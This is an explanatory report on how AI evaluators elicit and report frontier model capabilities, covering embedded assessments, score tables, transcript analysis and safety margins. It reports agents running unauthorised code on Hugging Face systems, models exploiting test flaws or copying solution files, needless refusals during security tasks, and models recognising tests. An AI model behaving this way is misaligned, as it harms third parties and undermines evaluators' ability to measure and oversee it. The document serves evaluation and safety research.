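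Evaluators with access to a finished model still miss much of its development. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, along with raw reasoning. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outsiders need to be present throughout development, because serious risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Its examples include a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal tests ran unauthorised code on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

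In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports, which is a change from needing a developer's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements are more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures, and they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's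 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

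Working inside the company doesn't by itself let evaluators determine whether a model could do a task it refuses. METR's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were better suited to that question than the Apollo and Transluce pilots, which concern alignment. If their terms allow it, embedded staff may be better placed to check the company's own capability scores by finding out which snapshot the company tested and reading the transcripts of failed attempts.

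## How to report results so that elicitation effort is visible

Embedded staff may be able to read the transcripts behind a score, but most people see only what the evaluator publishes, often a single percentage. Unless the evaluator also describes the safeguards, attempts, feedback and budget, readers can't tell what the score means.

### What to publish with a score

| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
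|---|---|
| Model version, provider and safeguards | Filters can change while the model stays the same, and a helpful-only version refuses less than the released one |
| Scaffold and tools | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 100% with another |
| Prompts tried, and on which tasks | A prompt tuned on the scoring tasks may not work on others |
| Number of attempts, and how they combine into a score | Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 |
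| Temperature and reasoning effort | Both affect how good and how varied the answers are |
| Kind of feedback, and which tests produced it | "Wrong" gives the model much less help than the expected answer does |
| Budget in tokens, turns, time or money | A run that hit a limit may have been close to success |
| Stopping rule | A loop that stops at the first correct answer needs someone, or something, to recognise it |
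| Number of runs with each outcome | Failures, refusals and broken tools all look like zeros in a pass rate |

A model's name doesn't always identify what the evaluator tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths, or with its internal numbers stored less precisely to save memory. Either can change what the model can do. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

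Developers also test several snapshots of a model under different names. In a November 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) notes that it called the same snapshot "Model 3 Early" in its longer assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Without that note, a reader couldn't have connected the two sets of results.

The stopping rule should include which answer counts, since an agent may replace a correct program with a wrong one.

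### One set of runs, five figures

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 computer security programming tasks and runs it five separate times on each, for a total of 500 runs. In each run, the model writes a program, sees any errors from a set of visible tests, and gets up to four repair rounds. The run ends when a program passes the visible tests or when the model has used all its repair rounds or 200,000 tokens. The evaluator uses hidden tests to decide whether a program is correct.

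The runs end like this:

| Outcome | Runs | What the evaluator could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the first program | 150 | Check the transcripts for cheating |
| Solved after repair | 75 | Check the transcripts for cheating |
| Failed | 125 | Try more attempts or better feedback |
| Refused by the model | 80 | Ask the developer to test a helpful-only version |
| Blocked by the provider | 20 | Ask for access without the filter |
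| Cut off at the token limit | 40 | Raise the limit |
| Broken by a fault in the test | 10 | Fix the fault and run the task again |

The last column is the main reason for counting the outcomes separately. A larger budget might let the 40 runs that hit the limit succeed, but it would not change the 80 refusals.

The evaluator can calculate at least five figures from these runs:

| Figure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
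|---|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score (pass@1) | 150 / 500 runs | 30% | How often does the first program work? |
| Score after repair | 225 / 500 runs | 45% | How often does a user get a working program by returning up to four errors? |
| pass@5 without repair | 48 / 100 tasks | 48% | How many tasks does at least one of five fresh programs solve? |
| Score among attempted runs | 225 / 390 runs | 58% | How often does the model succeed when it works on the task? |
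| Upper bound | 375 / 500 runs | 75% | How high could the score after repair have been without refusals, blocks, cut-offs and faults? |

The 390 attempted runs exclude refusals, blocks and broken tests but include the runs that the token limit cut off, because the model was working on the task. The 48 tasks in the third row come from checking the five first programs for each task. The upper bound assumes that all 150 unresolved runs would have succeeded. This bound applies only to this set-up, since some of the 125 failed runs might also have succeeded with more help.

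Extra attempts alone could explain the 15-point gain, because five fresh programs solved 48% of the tasks, slightly more than one program with up to four repairs. Someone who saw only the first two figures might attribute the gain to the error messages. The feedback may still have had some benefit that refusals hid, since refusals tend to hold back a repair loop more than fresh attempts.

Someone who could check programs automatically might combine repairs with fresh starts. Suppose the model solved 56 of the 100 tasks in at least one of the five runs, counting repairs. It made five real attempts at another 20 and failed every time. The remaining 24 had at least one refusal, block, cut-off or fault, so the evidence that they are beyond the model is weaker. Even for the 20, the evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a true success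 rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence.

With figures ranging from 30% to 75%, an evaluator could pick whichever suits the conclusion. Preregistration is one protection against this. The Network describes it as settling the aims and methods, and even reviewing a draft report of the results, before testing starts. An evaluator who states in advance which result will be the headline figure can still publish the others, but can't switch to a more convenient one afterwards.

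### What current guidance covers

AISI designed its July 2025 elicitation checklist mainly to standardise work among its own researchers. The researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and keep final test data out of the tuning. They also record techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Publishing these negative results would help outsiders too, since a low score is more convincing if the evaluator tried twenty prompts rather than one.

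According to the International Network's July 2026 guide, evaluators should document each change they make to the procedure, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also keep the full logs and state whether safeguards were on or off.

The Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they can make the final score much less precise on a small benchmark. If 25 of the 100 tasks in the example were left for the final score, and each was scored once as pass or fail, a result of 45% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, compared with 10 points for all 100. An evaluator with a small benchmark may do better to tune on a different set of similar tasks.

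The Network formally excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from the guide's scope, although it notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. The guide's practices don't include stating the kind of feedback or the stopping rule, the two details that matter most for an error-feedback loop.

It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on automated benchmarks. CAISI asked for comments by 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the Network still cited the initial public draft in July.

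The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, is more formal. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model's performance rather than a flaw in the test, so recording 80 refusals as failures would be a problem. It has external validity if it carries over to real conditions, which depends on whether real users have similar feedback and budgets. To reproduce the result, another team would need nearly everything in the first table.

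Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds and the precautions that follow from them. Researchers who publish a result should state which version of a threshold they used, because developers revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### METR's 2024 protocol and its current practice

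The example protocol in METR's 2024 *autonomy evals guide* went further than these documents by linking test results to decisions. Evaluators would improve an agent on one set of tasks and score it on another, with a token budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person for the same work. Someone would then read every run that fell short of full marks to check that the task, scoring or software hadn't caused the failure. METR's basic check on elicitation was whether another team could quickly and predictably raise the score.

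If the 95% confidence interval included a danger threshold, the protocol also required the evaluator to run more tests until the interval excluded the threshold, or to treat the model as being above it. This meant a model couldn't be rated below the threshold just because it had been tested too little.

METR acknowledged at the time that it had few hard tasks, and models have since outgrown them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. It would have needed more hard tasks to do so with tests alone. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic.

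By September, the balance had shifted further, and METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from those trends and from material Anthropic provided, which included 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests, run over ten business days. An outside evaluator should therefore also state which results it produced itself and which came from the developer. METR does this and discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

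### Sorting the runs correctly

The outcome counts are only as reliable as the method used to sort the runs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws on work at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations. Evaluators define the question, organise the transcripts, read some by hand, choose specific signs to look for, build a scanner to find them, check the scanner against human labels and use the results. A scanner can be a keyword search or a language model with instructions.

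In one example, agents scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Evaluators read the transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed others because the wording of refusals varied, including between model generations. An evaluator who relied on such a search would have counted some refusals as failures.

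Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading runs that ended near a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Runs near a limit may reveal faulty tools or a badly designed task, while a very short success may come from a shortcut.

The team removed incomplete runs before its analysis. That is reasonable when studying how agents behave, but an evaluator who calculated a score from the remaining transcripts could leave out the cut-off and broken runs. Removing those 50 runs from the earlier example would raise the score after repair from 45% to 50%.

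Missing tools can also make a model look less capable. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a scanner that finds attempts to use unavailable commands. Evaluators may then install those commands. CAISI, the US agency, contributed lessons from its search for cheating to the joint method, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### Feedback that a real user might not have

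One objection to scores from feedback loops is that the model gets help it wouldn't have outside the test. In Arimbur's experiment, for example, the error messages came from the scoring tests, but a programmer who asks for a new function usually has no complete set of tests for it.

How serious this is depends on whom the result is about. A company that maintains old software may have thousands of tests, so a score with test feedback fits its situation well. Someone attacking a computer system often gets similar feedback from the target, because they can see whether the attack gained access. For a beginner who can only run the program and copy any error message back to the model, the evaluator should return error messages without the expected answers.

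AISI uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. An evaluator could therefore publish one score for a novice with a chat window and another for a skilled group with tools, tests and a large budget.

Separating the visible tests from the hidden ones, as in the worked example, removes only part of the extra help, because visible tests may still supply details missing from the task description. Running the same tasks with and without feedback measures how much the help matters. For McFadyen and colleagues' agents on SWE-Bench Pro, feedback changed the final score by about three points.

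Error messages can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, whose error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later. In an error-feedback loop, the model might see such a clue in every repair round. Since models may refuse more or less often when they suspect a test, evaluators should read the error messages as the model receives them.

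### Guessing and exploiting the tests

Repeated attempts can also reward guessing. With correctness feedback, any model can answer a yes-or-no question in two attempts. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam before letting models submit repeated answers. Guessing is a much smaller problem with programs, because a random program has almost no chance of passing a good set of tests.

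A greater danger is that the model exploits a flaw in the test. If it has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 100 independent attempts, and pass@100 counts that as a success. A loop that stops as soon as the test passes makes this worse, because the model then has no chance to write a real solution.

Hidden tests catch programs that just store the visible answers. They don't help if the model finds a solution file that the evaluator left in the test environment, or looks up the solution online. The Network recommends isolating the environment, switching off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and scanning transcripts for cheating.

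Passes obtained by cheating should be counted separately, because they don't show whether the model could do the task. Suppose the evaluator in the example finds that the model copied a solution file in 15 of its 225 successful runs. The score after repair falls from 45% to 42%, but the upper bound stays at 75%, since the model might have solved those tasks without cheating. Recording the 15 runs as failures would understate the uncertainty.

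### Cost and comparisons between models

Heavy elicitation is expensive, and it can make comparisons unfair. If a team spends a month improving the scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. But using the same prompt for every model isn't necessarily fair either, because it may suit some models better than others.

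The Network proposes scoring every model the same way and choosing prompts and settings to suit the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to find out what each model can do, the prompts and settings may need to differ between models. An evaluator can also publish two results, one from a common set-up and one from the best set-up found for each model, much as ARC Prize does.

For budgets, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve and comparing models over the same wide range. Take two invented models:

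| Token budget | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 35 |
| 10 million | 45 | 60 |

Model A would be ahead in a test at 1 million tokens, but Model B would be far ahead at 10 million. The lower end of the curve indicates what people with little money could do with each model, and the upper end indicates what a well-funded group could do.

A shared range of budgets makes the comparison fairer but doesn't guarantee that either model reached its best performance. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what inference scaling can bring out. They also tested at most 100 tasks from each of the five main benchmarks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with published scores for the full sets. An evaluator who tests a subset to save money should publish which tasks it contains.

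Small organisations may not be able to afford a full curve for every model. The Network says it is an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice. A sensible compromise is to run a small trial first and spend more where the result could change a decision. If a model already crosses a danger threshold with a small budget, a larger budget won't change that finding.

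### Ceiling and floor

The best result from several attempts describes a model's ceiling, but people who depend on the model also need to know its floor, meaning what it gets right every time. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the two figures for five attempts are:

```
at least one success: 1 - (1 - 0.9)^5 = 99.999%
five successes:       0.9^5           = 59%
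```

The Network suggests using average accuracy (90% here) to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. Which result is the worst case depends on the risk, because an unsupervised agent may do harm when it fails, while an attacker's agent does harm when it succeeds.

In the worked example, suppose the model solved the same 30 of the 100 tasks in all five runs. The floor would then be 30%, and the ceiling would be at least 56%, the share of tasks it solved in one or more runs. A company that lets an agent change its software without supervision should give more weight to the floor. Someone assessing the risk of an attack should give more weight to the ceiling, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

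### When the safety argument depends on limited capability

Under-elicitation matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Among the limitations, it lists that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

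METR's assessment of that section relied on the same kind of argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

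If the tests understated what the models could do, the main reason for METR's judgement would be weaker, and there would be less evidence from safeguards or alignment to support it. Readers therefore need to know how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the models' abilities before deciding how far to trust the judgement. The review alone can't show this, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it requested no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

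METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined another part of the same report. METR had much better access than before, including extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model can pose little immediate risk and still be close enough to a threshold for measurement errors to matter.

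### Safety margins

A safety margin allows for capability that the test didn't bring out. Evaluators add the margin to the measured result and compare the total with a threshold, or they lower the threshold, which has the same effect.

METR's 2024 protocol included a step for this adjustment. It grouped tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the one before. Adding up the agent's success rates across the levels gave a total, `L`, which METR converted into a time horizon in hours:

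```
H = 4^L / 60
```

An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on higher levels, has an `L` of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Raising `L` by half a level doubles the horizon, because a full level multiplies it by 4.

METR gave one hour as a very conservative threshold below which catastrophic risk seemed unlikely. Suppose an agent's measured horizon was 40 minutes, and earlier experience suggested that further elicitation could add half a level. The adjusted horizon would be 80 minutes, so the evaluator should treat the agent as above the threshold. Frontier agents now complete much longer tasks, which makes the one-hour figure obsolete, but the same adjustment works with any threshold.

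The slope of a success curve can help set the margin. Suppose the model in the worked example gains 5 points with each doubling of its token budget, and the danger threshold is a score of 60%. Its measured score after repair is 45%, but an attacker with eight times the budget would gain another 15 points and reach the threshold. This assumes the slope stays the same, which it may not. The unresolved runs are a more immediate problem, since the upper bound of 75% is already above the threshold. The evaluator should resolve enough of those runs to narrow the range before concluding the model falls short.

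The right margin also depends on whether the developer plans to release the model's weights. If it does, anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't undo the release. A developer that keeps the weights may be able to accept a smaller margin, because it can add filters or withdraw access when someone finds a better elicitation method, as long as it learns of the method in time.

No margin can reliably cover techniques that nobody has tried. AISI hopes that elicitation experiments can help to forecast later models' capabilities, which would give evaluators better evidence for setting a margin. Too large a margin puts harmless models above the threshold and gives developers less reason to take the result seriously.

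Developers can also build the allowance into the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Such a threshold can take effect before any test confirms the capability, but outsiders then need to see the reasoning behind the forecast as well as the test scores.
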